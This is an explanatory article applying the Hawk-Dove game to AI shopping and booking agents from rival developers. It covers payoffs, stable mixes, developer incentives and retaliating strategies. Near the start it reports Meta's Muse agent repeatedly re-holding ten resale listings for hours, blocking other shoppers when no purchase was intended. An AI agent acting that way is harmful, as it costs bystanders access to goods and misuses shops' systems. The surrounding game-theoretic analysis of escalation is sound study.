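# Hawk-Dove dynamics among AI agents from different developers

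## The Hawk-Dove game and what it represents among AI agents

The Hawk-Dove game is a model from evolutionary biology of contests in which two parties want the same thing and each can either escalate or give way. Biologists use it to predict which of these habits lasts in a population where the more successful habit becomes more common. The model can also describe AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking on a user's behalf. Agents built by different companies meet at the same shops and booking sites, and some of them push where others yield.

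Suppose two households each want groceries delivered on Friday evening, and the shop has one slot left. Each household has left the order to a purchasing agent, and the two agents come from different developers, the companies that train the underlying models. An agent can insist on the slot, reserving it again whenever the reservation lapses, or give way and book Saturday. If only one agent insists, it gets the slot at once. If both insist, they keep trying to reserve it until the shop's software locks one account for suspicious activity, and the other household gets the slot. If neither insists, chance decides which household gets the slot, and neither account is locked.

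The shop is invented, but such agents exist. *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* (Stenlund, 2026) names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Instinct among the companies that launched buying agents within the past year. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in their traffic. *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that the reporter Mia Sato asked Meta's agent Muse to put ten listings from a resale site into a cart. Muse put them back each time the 20-minute hold ran out, which kept them from other shoppers for hours, though Sato did not intend to buy. This is close to the insistent behaviour, but the account describes no rival agent trying to get the same items.

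### The payoff table

A Hawk escalates until it wins or suffers damage. A Dove shares with another Dove and yields to any agent that escalates. V is the value of the slot, and C is the damage to the loser of a fight, here the locked account. Each cell shows what the agent on the left earns on average.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V−C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

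Suppose the slot is worth 40 to either household and a locked account costs 100. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, which averages −30. A Hawk that meets a Dove gains 40, and the Dove gains and loses nothing. Two Doves average 20 each, because a delivery slot can't be split and each has an even chance of getting it. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) uses the same payoffs, with the cost written as D, and also gives two peaceful contestants equal chances of winning the whole prize. The table also assumes that the two sides are evenly matched, with the same stake and the same exposure to harm.

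Hawks and Doves can coexist in the long run only if C exceeds V. In a population of almost all Doves, a lone Hawk earns 40 per contest while the Doves earn 20, so Hawks always spread. Whether Doves can spread among Hawks depends on the cost of fighting. When C is 100, Hawks average −30 against each other and a lone Dove gets 0, so Doves spread. Each type therefore does better when it is rare, and neither drives the other out. If a locked account cost only 20, two Hawks would average +10, a Dove among them would still get 0, and escalating would be the better choice against both types.

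### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Holding course corresponds to Hawk and swerving to Dove, and the outcomes rank in the same order. A driver does best by holding course while the other swerves, second best if both swerve, third best by swerving alone, and worst in a crash. An experiment that asks a language model to dare or swerve therefore gives it the Hawk-Dove choice, although the payoff for a crash varies between experiments.

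Hawk-Dove is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma because both games reward aggression against a peaceful partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns most by defecting against a cooperator, less when both cooperate, still less when both defect, and least by cooperating with a defector. In Hawk-Dove the two lowest payoffs are reversed, so a player facing an aggressor does worse by fighting than by giving in.

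That exchange reverses the best reply to an aggressor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to defect, because a player who keeps cooperating gets the lowest payoff in the table. In Hawk-Dove, the best reply to a Hawk is to yield, and an agent that fights back loses 30 on average in the delivery case. Defection takes over completely in a population playing the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, while a Hawk-Dove population settles into a mixture of Hawks and Doves. The size of the shop's penalty determines which game the two purchasing agents are playing. A penalty of 100 makes it Hawk-Dove, and a penalty of 20 puts the payoffs in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

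Much of the evidence on language models concerns cooperation in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers by playing them against fixed strategies, themselves and one another. The divergence in its title is good evidence that developers' models differ in disposition, but weaker evidence about how many of them are Doves. A model that punishes defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma is only following its own interest, and it would back away from a Hawk for the same reason.

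### Stability and change

The theory began with a puzzle about animals. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Biologists had usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether it could pay the individual, and simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Winning earned 60 points and serious injury cost 100, with up to 20 more for a contestant that avoided serious injury and a long contest. The Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other. The yielding strategy, which they called Mouse, averaged 19.5 against Hawks simply by leaving early, so a population of Hawks was open to it. A population of Mice was no safer, since a Hawk among them averaged 80 and the Mice only 29. (The other three strategies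 adjust to what the opponent does.)

Maynard Smith and Price also noted that fighting to the end would instead be the best policy if retreating unhurt were as bad for an animal as serious injury, as when its whole reproductive success depends on a single battle. A household that needs medicine on Friday and has no other way to get it is in much the same position, because V now exceeds C.

Their paper also gave the field its main test of stability. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it, where to invade means to earn more than the residents while still rare, and so to spread. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

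- E(S, S) > E(T, S): the residents do better against each other than the newcomer does against them.
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T): the newcomer does equally well against residents, but residents do better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other.

The tie-breaking condition rules out a slow takeover by a newcomer that only equals the residents. Such a newcomer may become more common by luck, and once its copies begin to meet, it will spread if they earn more from each other than the residents earn from them. Dove is not an ESS because a Hawk earns V against a Dove, while another Dove earns only V/2. When C exceeds V, Hawk is not an ESS either, because a Hawk earns (V−C)/2 against another Hawk, which is less than the zero a Dove gets. The ESS in that case is to escalate with probability V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker observed that this mixture can arise either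 because every individual varies its behaviour from one contest to the next or because the population contains fixed Hawks and fixed Doves in the same proportion. They added a limit that matters for software: an ESS is stable only against the alternatives included in the model.

Replicator dynamics describe how a population's mix of strategies changes over time, which the ESS test leaves out. A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less, and the change is faster the further its earnings are from the average. With the delivery-slot numbers and 10% Hawks, a Hawk averages 33 per contest and a Dove 18, so the Hawks' share grows. At 80% Hawks, a Hawk averages −16 and a Dove 4, so the Hawks' share shrinks. A mix is stable if these dynamics return the population to it after a small disturbance.

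The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a result by the economist Karl Schlag showing that a population can follow the replicator dynamics through imitation, without genes. Each player occasionally picks another at random, compares their latest payoffs, and, if the other player earned more, copies that player with a probability proportional to the difference.

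### From animals to AI agents

In a Hawk-Dove game among AI agents, the players are the deployed agents. Each agent's strategy is how readily it escalates or yields by default, when its user has given no instruction about this. The developer sets this default in training, deliberately or not, and every agent that runs on the model starts from it.

Models differ in how readily they play Hawk. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten openly downloadable models play five games and concluded that "choosing a model is choosing a strategy". In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and the larger version never did. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where agents could attack or do nothing in a repeated security dilemma, models also differed greatly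 in how belligerent they were to begin with. The Granite result makes it harder to label companies Hawkish or Dovish, since the disposition belongs to the model and one developer's product line included both types.

In place of reproduction, AI agents undergo selection, meaning any process that makes better-earning agents more common. Users may buy the agent that gets the slots, and developers may imitate a rival whose agent does well, which comes close to Schlag's copying rule. A developer may also retrain its model on the results of past contests. Retraining departs from the replicator model in one respect, because it can produce a strategy that nobody has tried, while imitation can only spread strategies already in use.

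Software can also select models automatically. Mammadli and colleagues tested programs that choose which model will play each round of a game. The most successful program estimated how well each model had done and favoured those that had done best, but it still did worse than the best single model. Its score gave equal weight to winnings in the game and low running costs. Customers also care about price, so a Hawkish model could spread because it is cheap, regardless of how much it wins by escalating.

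An agent's market share may also be a poor guide to its payoffs, because users may choose it simply because it is popular. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) simulates diners who choose among five restaurants only by how full each one is, regardless of food quality. The lead changes over the evening if diners copy in proportion to the crowd, but one restaurant comes to dominate if they favour crowded places more than proportionately.

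### Where the model fits badly

Replicator dynamics assume a very large population that changes in small steps, but there are few AI developers. If five developers had equal market shares and each shipped a single model with a fixed disposition, the proportion of Hawks could change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and one update could move the population well past its stable mix.

Each model also runs in many copies, and those copies meet each other. If a developer's agents are all Hawks, some of their fights will have its customers on both sides, which gives the developer a reason for restraint that a lone Hawk lacks. The biological counterpart is kin selection, which acts through the effect of an individual's behaviour on its relatives. Maynard Smith and Price expected it to work against excessively dangerous weapons. Among AI agents, the strength of the effect would depend on how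 often copies of one model compete for the same thing.

Users can override the default. Someone who tells an agent to get the Friday slot no matter what may turn a Dove into a Hawk for that encounter. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can customise how their Muse agent communicates, although an agent can be brusque and still yield. Smaller cues also affect how agents play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that English prompts produced the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts the most unconditional cooperation, and that the agent listed as "Agent 1" in the instructions tended to play more aggressively. A default is therefore better thought of as a tendency to escalate under given conditions, and the proportion of Hawks as the proportion of encounters in which an agent plays Hawk.

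Finally, unlike animals, agents meet on sites whose owners can change the payoffs or stop the contest. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers accept shopping agents and others, including Amazon, block them. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* mentions that the booking platform Resy has told customers not to point automated agents at it. A shop raises C by locking accounts quickly and lowers it by tolerating endless reservations. The harm may also fall on bystanders instead of the contestants. In Sato's test, the people who lost out were shoppers who found ten listings unavailable. Such harm doesn't change the contestants' payoffs, so it doesn't make escalation less attractive to them.

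## Which mixes are stable in the basic model, and how often agents clash

When C exceeds V, selection moves the proportion of Hawks to V/C and keeps it there. A shop that raises the penalty for fighting increases C and so lowers this proportion. The examples below use V = 4 and C = 10, which are the delivery-slot values divided by ten, so the ratio is unchanged.

### Deriving the stable share

Let p be the proportion of Hawks, and suppose that agents meet opponents at random from the whole population. Any agent then faces a Hawk with probability p and a Dove with probability 1 − p. Weighting the payoffs in the table by these probabilities gives each type's average earnings:

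- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (V − Cp)/2, the Hawk's advantage. It is zero when p = V/C, which is 40% in the example. There, a Hawk loses 3 on average in the 40% of its encounters that are with other Hawks and gains 4 in the rest, so it averages 1.2. A Dove gets nothing from Hawks and 2 on average from other Doves, so it also averages 1.2. If everyone were a Dove, everyone would average 2.

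The mix is stable at 40% Hawks because Hawks do better than Doves below that share and worse above it. This is why Hawks spread from 10% in the delivery-slot example and declined from 80%.

Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*, write the replicator dynamics for this game as

dp/dt = ½(V − Cp) p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) slows the change when either type is scarce, because there are few examples to copy. With 1% Hawks, each Hawk has about four times the advantage it would have at 30%, but the Hawks' share grows less than a fifth as fast. A largely peaceful population can therefore look settled for some time after the first Hawks appear.

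If the 40% comes instead from identical agents that each escalate in 40% of encounters, a newcomer averages 1.2 whatever it does, so whether it can spread depends on the tie-breaking condition for an ESS. If the newcomer escalates with probability q, the residents average C(V/C − q)²/2 more against it than it averages against its own copies. This is positive for every q other than V/C, so the newcomer can't spread. Against pure Hawks, for instance, the residents average −1.2, while the Hawks average −3 against each other. A teaching page, University of Florida's *The Hawk-Dove Game*, reaches the same result numerically by computing the payoff for every pair of strategies. Both arguments cover only agents with a fixed probability of escalating, and leave out Retaliators and Bullies, which react to the opponent's behavior.

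Galanthay and colleagues point out that V and C are hard to measure even in animals, which has made the model difficult to test. They treat V as proportional to the amount of food available, so more food produces more Hawks. For purchasing agents, scarcity may instead produce more Hawks, because losing the last slot of the week hurts a household more than losing one of fifty.

They also show that the single stable mix depends on V being constant. In a version where consumers deplete the food and so lower V, an all-Hawk population and a mixed one can both be stable for some parameter values if deaths from causes other than fighting are rare. A larger initial share of Hawks generally favours the all-Hawk outcome.

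### Clashes and the damage they do

Two Hawks meet and clash with probability p². At the stable mix, the clash rate is (V/C)², or 16% in the example. Another 48% of encounters pair a Hawk with a Dove, and in the remaining 36% two Doves share. Each clash reduces the loser's payoff by C, so the expected loss per encounter is (V/C)² × C = V²/C, which is 1.6 in the example, or 0.8 per agent. This equals the difference between the average payoff of 2 in an all-Dove population and the average of 1.2 at the stable mix.

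The next table keeps V at 4 and varies the cost of losing a fight.

| C | Hawks at the stable mix | Encounters that are clashes | Expected loss per encounter | Average earnings per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 0.4 | 1.8 |

When the penalty for a fight, C, exceeds V, doubling it makes clashes a quarter as common and halves the total damage. When C is below V, everyone is a Hawk, every encounter is a clash, and the damage per encounter is C. Damage therefore rises with the penalty until C equals V and falls afterwards. If V is 4, a shop that raised its penalty from 2 to 6 would increase the long-run damage from 2 to about 2.7 per encounter. The penalty would have to exceed 8 to bring damage below its original level.

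These figures also assume that selection has had time to adjust the proportion of Hawks to the current stakes. Suppose 40% of agents are Hawks because developers tuned them where a lost fight cost 10, and users then deploy them where a lost fight costs 40. Clashes still occur in 16% of encounters. The expected loss from fights is 6.4 per encounter, sixteen times what it would be if the mix had adjusted to the new cost, and each agent loses an average of 1.2 per encounter.

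Such mismatches are likely with AI agents, because one default disposition may cover many kinds of task. If an agent escalates equally readily everywhere, selection can only fit its disposition to the average contest, and the stable share of Hawks is average V divided by average C. For example, if every contest is worth 4, and the cost is 10 in nine out of ten contests and 100 in the rest, the average cost is 19. Then 21% of agents are Hawks and 4.4% of encounters are clashes, in mild and dangerous contests alike. If agents had adapted to the dangerous contests separately, only 0.16% of those would be clashes. Overall damage is lower than with separate adaptation, because the rare dangerous contests make agents more cautious in the mild ones, but more than half of it comes from the dangerous tenth. An agent that escalated less as the cost rose would avoid much of this damage, and measured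 escalation rates help show whether language models do this.

### When a few developers supply all the agents

In the derivation of V/C, every agent is a separate competitor, too small to affect the mix. A large developer's choice does affect the mix, because its agents also meet each other. Suppose one developer supplies a share s of all agents, all other agents are Doves, and the developer wants to maximize its own customers' earnings.

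If it also ships Doves, its customers average V/2. If it ships Hawks, a share s of their encounters are with other Hawks from the same developer, and the rest are with Doves. They then average

s(V − C)/2 + (1 − s)V

If a developer ships Hawks instead of Doves, each of its customers gains V/2 per encounter with an outsider and loses C/2 per encounter with a fellow customer. The gains outweigh the losses only if the developer's share, s, is below V/(V + C), which is 28.6% in the example. Switching to Hawks raises the customers' average payoff from 2 to 2.6 at a share of 20%, but lowers it to about 1.7 at a share of one third. A higher C lowers the threshold, to about 9% when C is 40.

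The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Agents mix uniformly, so that they meet copies of themselves in proportion to market share. If a developer's customers cluster in one city and use the same shops, they meet each other more often, and the relevant s is higher.
- Each developer ships a single disposition, all Hawk or all Dove.
- Agents do not recognise their own kind. An agent that could would share with its fellow customers and escalate against everyone else, which pays against a population of Doves at any market share below 100%.

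The second assumption matters most. *Altruism in groups* (Brunetti, El-Azouzi and Altman, 2014) models populations made up of groups whose members interact individually but maximise the group's total payoff. Its stability conditions imply that all-Dove is never stable if a group can make only some of its members aggressive. Clashes within the group require two of its Hawks to meet, so they grow with the square of its Hawk share, while gains from outsiders grow in direct proportion to that share. Making a few members Hawks therefore always raises the group's total payoff. A developer with 30% of the market, just above the threshold, would lower its customers' average payoff from 2 to 1.9 by making all its agents Hawks, but would raise it to about 2.3 by making 47% of them Hawks or having each agent escalate 47% of the time.

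Developers can do this in practice, since one company's models can differ in disposition, as IBM's Granite versions did in the game of Chicken. The 28.6% threshold therefore protects a peaceful population only against a developer that changes all its models at once.

Group size still matters when developers can mix dispositions. In an example with V = 2 and C = 3, Brunetti and colleagues found that a group making up less than a quarter of the population can be entirely aggressive while the other group yields. As the smaller group grows and its members meet each other more often, it becomes less aggressive. For N developers of equal size, Brunetti and colleagues' formula for the equilibrium Hawk share reduces to (V/C)(N − 1)/(N + 1). The table compares this share with the case where each developer has to choose one disposition, again with V = 4 and C = 10.

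| Equal-sized developers | Hawks, one disposition each | Hawks, mixing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Very many | 40% | 40% |

When five developers each give all their agents one disposition, the mix is stable when exactly one developer ships Hawks. If a second switched to Hawks, its customers' average payoff would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Clashes make up 4% of encounters, all between agents from the Hawkish developer. That developer's customers still average 2.6, compared with 1.6 for everyone else.

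That difference is also a reason not to rely on the threshold, which assumes that a developer cares about its customers' absolute earnings. A developer competing for users may care more about beating its rivals. At a market share of 30%, an all-Hawk developer gives its customers 1.9, less than the 2 they would get if it shipped Doves. But its rivals' customers get only 1.4, so users comparing agents would still move to the Hawks. The Hawks' lead disappears only when they reach 40% of the market, which is V/C again. Large developers therefore reduce aggression only to the extent that they count the losses their agents inflict on each other, while users switching between brands encourage aggression.

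### Buyers and sellers

In the model so far, any agent can meet any other and nothing distinguishes the two sides, but many negotiations have fixed roles. If buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents, the two groups are separate populations, each with its own proportion of Hawks, and the 40% mix is no longer stable.

When buyers and sellers are separate populations, a buyer's advantage from escalating depends on how many sellers are Hawks, and a seller's depends on how many buyers are. Suppose both groups start at 40% Hawks and the buyers' share rises to 45%. Sellers now do worse by escalating than by yielding, so they yield more often. This makes escalating more advantageous for buyers, who do it more, and the gap between the groups widens. Eventually all buyers escalate and all sellers yield, or the reverse if the sellers' share had risen first. In a single population, an increase in Hawks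 would correct itself because it would make being a Hawk less advantageous.

Clashes then disappear, and average earnings rise from 1.2 to 2, as high as in an all-Dove population. But one side gets 4 per encounter and the other gets nothing. A yielding seller can't do better by changing its strategy alone, since escalating against a Hawkish buyer loses 3 on average.

Even a difference as slight as who arrived first can serve as a role. An agent that escalates when it arrived first and yields when it arrived second follows what Maynard Smith called the bourgeois strategy. Agents that all do this never clash, and each averages a payoff of 2 if it arrives first half the time. A Hawk among them averages only 0.5 because it fights whenever it arrives second. The strategy prevents clashes only if both agents agree about who arrived first. If each has grounds to think it did, both will escalate.

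Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested these predictions on undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 players and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds, in which players could switch freely between Hawk and Dove, neutrally labelled A and B. V was 12 and C was 18, and everyone received an extra 3 whatever they chose. In ten of the periods, each player earned the average payoff against all the others. In the other ten, the players were split into two groups, and each player earned the average payoff against the opposite group only. Half the sessions used the two arrangements in reverse order. The players knew that both arrangements existed but not which was in force, and the screen gave no obvious clue, so they couldn't deliberately coordinate on the change.

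The theory predicts two-thirds Hawks in a single population. With two populations, it predicts that one will be all Hawks and the other all Doves. Oprea and colleagues estimated the following values for the end of a period. The gap is the difference in Hawk play between the more and the less aggressive group. In the one-population case, chance alone should produce a gap of about 21 points. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

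| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk play | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0% | 3.7% | 33.3% | 27.5% |

With one population, play closely matched the prediction within seconds. Many players seemed to specialise in one of the two actions, so the mix came at least partly from differences between players. With two populations, play moved towards the prediction but did not fully reach it. At the end, on average, one player in the aggressive group was still playing Dove and one or two in the yielding group were still playing Hawk. Players in the yielding group lost less by deviating than those in the aggressive group, which may explain why the aggressive group converged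 more fully.

The previous period's outcome helped decide which group ended up yielding. Each period began with a random assignment of Hawk and Dove. When the assignment clearly favoured the group that had ended the previous period as the aggressive one, that group became the aggressor again in 17 of 19 cases, compared with 9 of 20 when the assignment clearly favoured the other group. Hawk play also jumped at the start of the two-population periods, then declined. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the two sides were pursuing vendettas that faded as losses mounted.

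The experiment supports the model's account of how people adjust when they continuously see the results of their choices. Agents with a fixed disposition wouldn't switch within two minutes, so the same adjustment would have to come from users, developers or retraining.

### When agents learn from a few encounters

Which mixes are stable depends on the information available to whoever makes the adjustment. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) starts by observing that the two-population prediction fits house sales badly. Buyers and sellers usually divide the gains fairly evenly, and negotiations often fail, whereas the model predicts that one side takes most of the gain and every sale goes through. The paper replaces the assumption that the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common with a cruder rule. Each newcomer tries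 both actions a few times, keeps the one that did better on average, and never changes again.

In the example with V = 4 and C = 10, the lopsided outcome is unstable if new agents try each action only twice. Suppose nearly all buyers are Hawks and nearly all sellers are Doves. A new seller who meets one Dove buyer while trying Hawk scores 4 once and, counting a clash at its average value, −3 once. The average of 0.5 is better than the zero that Doves get from Hawk buyers, so the seller becomes a Hawk permanently. A new buyer who meets one of these rare Hawk sellers may likewise conclude that Dove scores better. Hawk sellers and Dove buyers make each other more common, and both populations end up mixed, with clashes. With three trials of each action, meeting one Dove buyer leaves the seller's Hawk average at about −0.7, so the seller stays a Dove and the lopsided outcome is stable again.

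This mechanism fits users who try an agent on a couple of purchases better than developers with records of thousands of encounters. But those users needn't be in the majority. Arigapudi and colleagues also study newcomers who know the payoffs and respond to a sample of their opponents' actions. In that case, an even-handed mix can be stable when most agents observe the other side perfectly and a small minority rely on small samples, provided V/C is far enough from one half. They note that the interface in Oprea and colleagues' experiment favoured the standard prediction because it showed players exactly what each action would earn. They expect players who see only their own opponent's behaviour to settle on a mix for some values of V/C.

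Roles may also overlap, as when an agent buys tickets for one user and resells them for another. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, consider two groups whose members meet both their own group and the other one, and behave the same way towards both. If fewer than half of all encounters are between groups, both groups settle at the one-population mix, with a V/C share of Hawks. If the share of encounters between groups exceeds both V/C and 1 − V/C, which means exceeding 60% when V = 4 and C = 10, one group always escalates and the other always yields. Between 50% and that threshold, one group uses a single action and the other mixes. At 55%, for example, one group would yield every time and 89% of the other would be Hawks.

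Their laboratory experiment largely confirmed this, although there were fewer Hawks than predicted where both groups mixed, and the point at which the groups split varied considerably between sessions. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Neue Publikation in Journal of Economic Theory* (2021) describes a later paper by the same economists that extends the theory to all symmetric two-player, two-action games. For agents trading on both sides of a market, occasional encounters across roles are therefore not enough to make one side yield.

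### When fighting ability changes too

Everything above takes C as given, but an agent can become better at fighting. A purchasing agent might reserve slots faster or keep trying longer, which would change its chances of winning and possibly the damage to the loser.

Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let such an ability evolve alongside the tendency to escalate. Both contestants' abilities determine who is likely to win an escalated fight and how much the loser suffers. They asked whether evolution would make fights less harmful, as the restraint seen in animal contests might suggest, and found that the harm can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how ability affects the fight.

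The proportion of Hawks multiplied by the cost of losing stays constant at V at every stage where the whole population has the same ability and has settled on its stable mix. Király and colleagues interpret this product as the average worst-case cost of playing Hawk. An agent that always escalates meets a Hawk with probability V/C and, if it loses every such fight, incurs C each time. By contrast, the expected loss per encounter is V²/C, which falls as fights become more dangerous.

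Their worked example shows how ability can settle below its maximum. The prize is worth 1, losing to an equally able opponent costs 4, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its ability. Ability runs from 0 to 1 and stabilises at 5/8, with 25% Hawks. A slightly stronger fighter would win more often but suffer more when it lost, as a reckless animal might, and at 5/8 these effects cancel out. In this example, the cost of a fight between equals is the same at every level of ability, so the frequency of clashes doesn't change as ability evolves.

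The product stays constant only if behaviour adapts much faster than ability. That is plausible for an animal that can learn to avoid fights within its lifetime while its strength evolves over generations. For AI agents, ability could change faster than behaviour if developers release more capable models several times a year but leave the default disposition largely unchanged. Suppose new capabilities double the cost of losing from 10 to 20 while 40% of agents remain Hawks. The expected loss per encounter then doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, whereas at the new stable mix it would fall to 0.8.

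## When exploiters can invade a population that yields

Hawks and Doves act the same way whatever the opponent does. An agent that reacts to its opponent can instead share until the opponent attacks, or attack and retreat if the opponent fights back. Agents that fight back can protect a peaceful population, and how many are needed depends on how much an exploiter loses when it meets one.

### The 1973 computer contest

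In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, populations of Hawks and of yielding Mice could both be invaded. The simulation also included three strategies that respond to the opponent. Contestants took turns, each using a conventional tactic, like a snake's wrestling, using a dangerous one, like a snake's fangs, or retreating. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured contestant always retreated.

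- A Retaliator uses conventional tactics until the opponent does something dangerous, then replies in kind.
- A Bully uses dangerous tactics against a peaceful opponent, switches to conventional ones when the opponent hits back, and retreats if it is hit again.
- A Prober-Retaliator mostly behaves like a Retaliator but tries a dangerous tactic on about 5% of its moves. It stops if the opponent retaliates and presses on if not.

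The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Hawk | Mouse | Retaliator | Bully | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

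In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator earns 29, and no other strategy earns more. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an ESS. They expected Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators to make up most of the population, and mutation to supply a few individuals with other strategies.

Probing helps only against Mice. A Prober-Retaliator scores 27.7 more than a Retaliator against each Mouse it meets and 2.1 less against each Retaliator, so it does better than a Retaliator once Mice exceed 7% of the population. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that a real population always contains some Mice, because young, old, sick and injured animals yield regardless of their genes.

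### Two corrections

A Mouse among Retaliators also earns 29, and so do two Mice together. Retaliator therefore fails the same paper's tie-breaking condition for an ESS, and Mice can become more common by chance. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (1981), Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues analysed the replicator dynamics of a simplified version of the contest. They found that Mice can drift into a population of Retaliators until Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators can enter, after which the population may cycle back to Retaliators.

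The drift stops if a peaceful contest wastes more than the prize is worth. In one of their numerical examples, the prize is worth 4, two peaceful contestants waste 6 between them, and an injury loses a contestant 10. The stable population is then two-thirds Retaliators and one-third Bullies, because a Bully that meets a Retaliator leaves at once and avoids the long contest.

The other correction is that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable, which Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found in 1975. The table above supports this. With about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both average 20.4, while a lone Mouse would average 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* explains that Retaliators attract the population only weakly in the original game, because small changes in the payoffs can change the result. Adjusting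 the payoffs to remove this fragility makes the Retaliator outcome properly stable, but the mixture of Hawks and Bullies then appears as a competing outcome.

Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that a species' ancestral behaviour determines which outcome it reaches. Retaliators entering a mixture of Hawks and Bullies would have to make up about 21% of the population to do better than the residents. Unlike a single mutant animal, a large developer could introduce that many with one release.

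### How many Retaliators keep exploiters out

The next table adds Retaliators and Bullies to the basic game with V = 4 and C = 10.

| | Hawk | Dove | Retaliator | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Retaliator** | −3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Bully** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A lone Bully can invade a population of Doves as easily as a lone Hawk can, since both earn 4 per encounter against Doves. If a share r of the population are Retaliators and the rest are Doves, the residents never fight each other and all average 2 per encounter.

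- A rare Hawk averages 4(1 − r) − 3r. This falls below 2 when r exceeds V/(V + C), or 28.6%.
- A rare Bully averages 4(1 − r), because it retreats from Retaliators unhurt. This falls below 2 only when r exceeds 50%.

The Hawk's threshold equals the market share above which a developer loses by shipping only Hawks, because in both cases the chance of meeting an opponent that fights back limits the Hawk.

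Retaliators keep an exploiter out once their share of the population exceeds a threshold of G/(G + L), where G is what the exploiter gains, compared with sharing, when its opponent yields, and L is what it loses, compared with sharing, when its opponent fights back. Hawks and Bullies both gain V/2 from a Dove. A Hawk loses C/2 against a Retaliator, but a Bully loses only the V/2 it would have earned by sharing, so the Bully's threshold is 50% whatever the values of V and C. Raising C, the cost of a lost fight, to 40 would lower the Hawk's threshold to 9% and leave the Bully's unchanged.

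Under the 1973 payoffs, the thresholds are higher in a population of Mice and Retaliators. Retaliators must make up 52% of the population to exclude a Hawk, 75% to exclude a Bully and 93% to exclude a Prober-Retaliator. The Prober-Retaliator is the hardest to exclude because it loses so little when a probe fails.

A shop could exclude Bullies more easily by charging for each attempt to escalate, whether or not a fight follows. A fee of 1 per attempt would halve a Bully's gain from Doves and raise its loss against Retaliators from 2 to 3, which would lower the share of Retaliators needed to keep Bullies out to 25%. A fee of 2 would eliminate the gain from Doves.

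The outcome of an invasion depends on the invader. Bullies take the whole prize from Doves but surrender it to Retaliators, so Doves become scarcer. Once Doves make up less than half the population, Bullies earn less than Retaliators and die out. Hawks do more damage to the defence Retaliators provide, because a Retaliator loses 3 on average against a Hawk while a Dove loses nothing. If Hawks enter a population with too few Retaliators, the Retaliators disappear first and the population moves to the basic mix of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves. Bullies can then replace those Doves.

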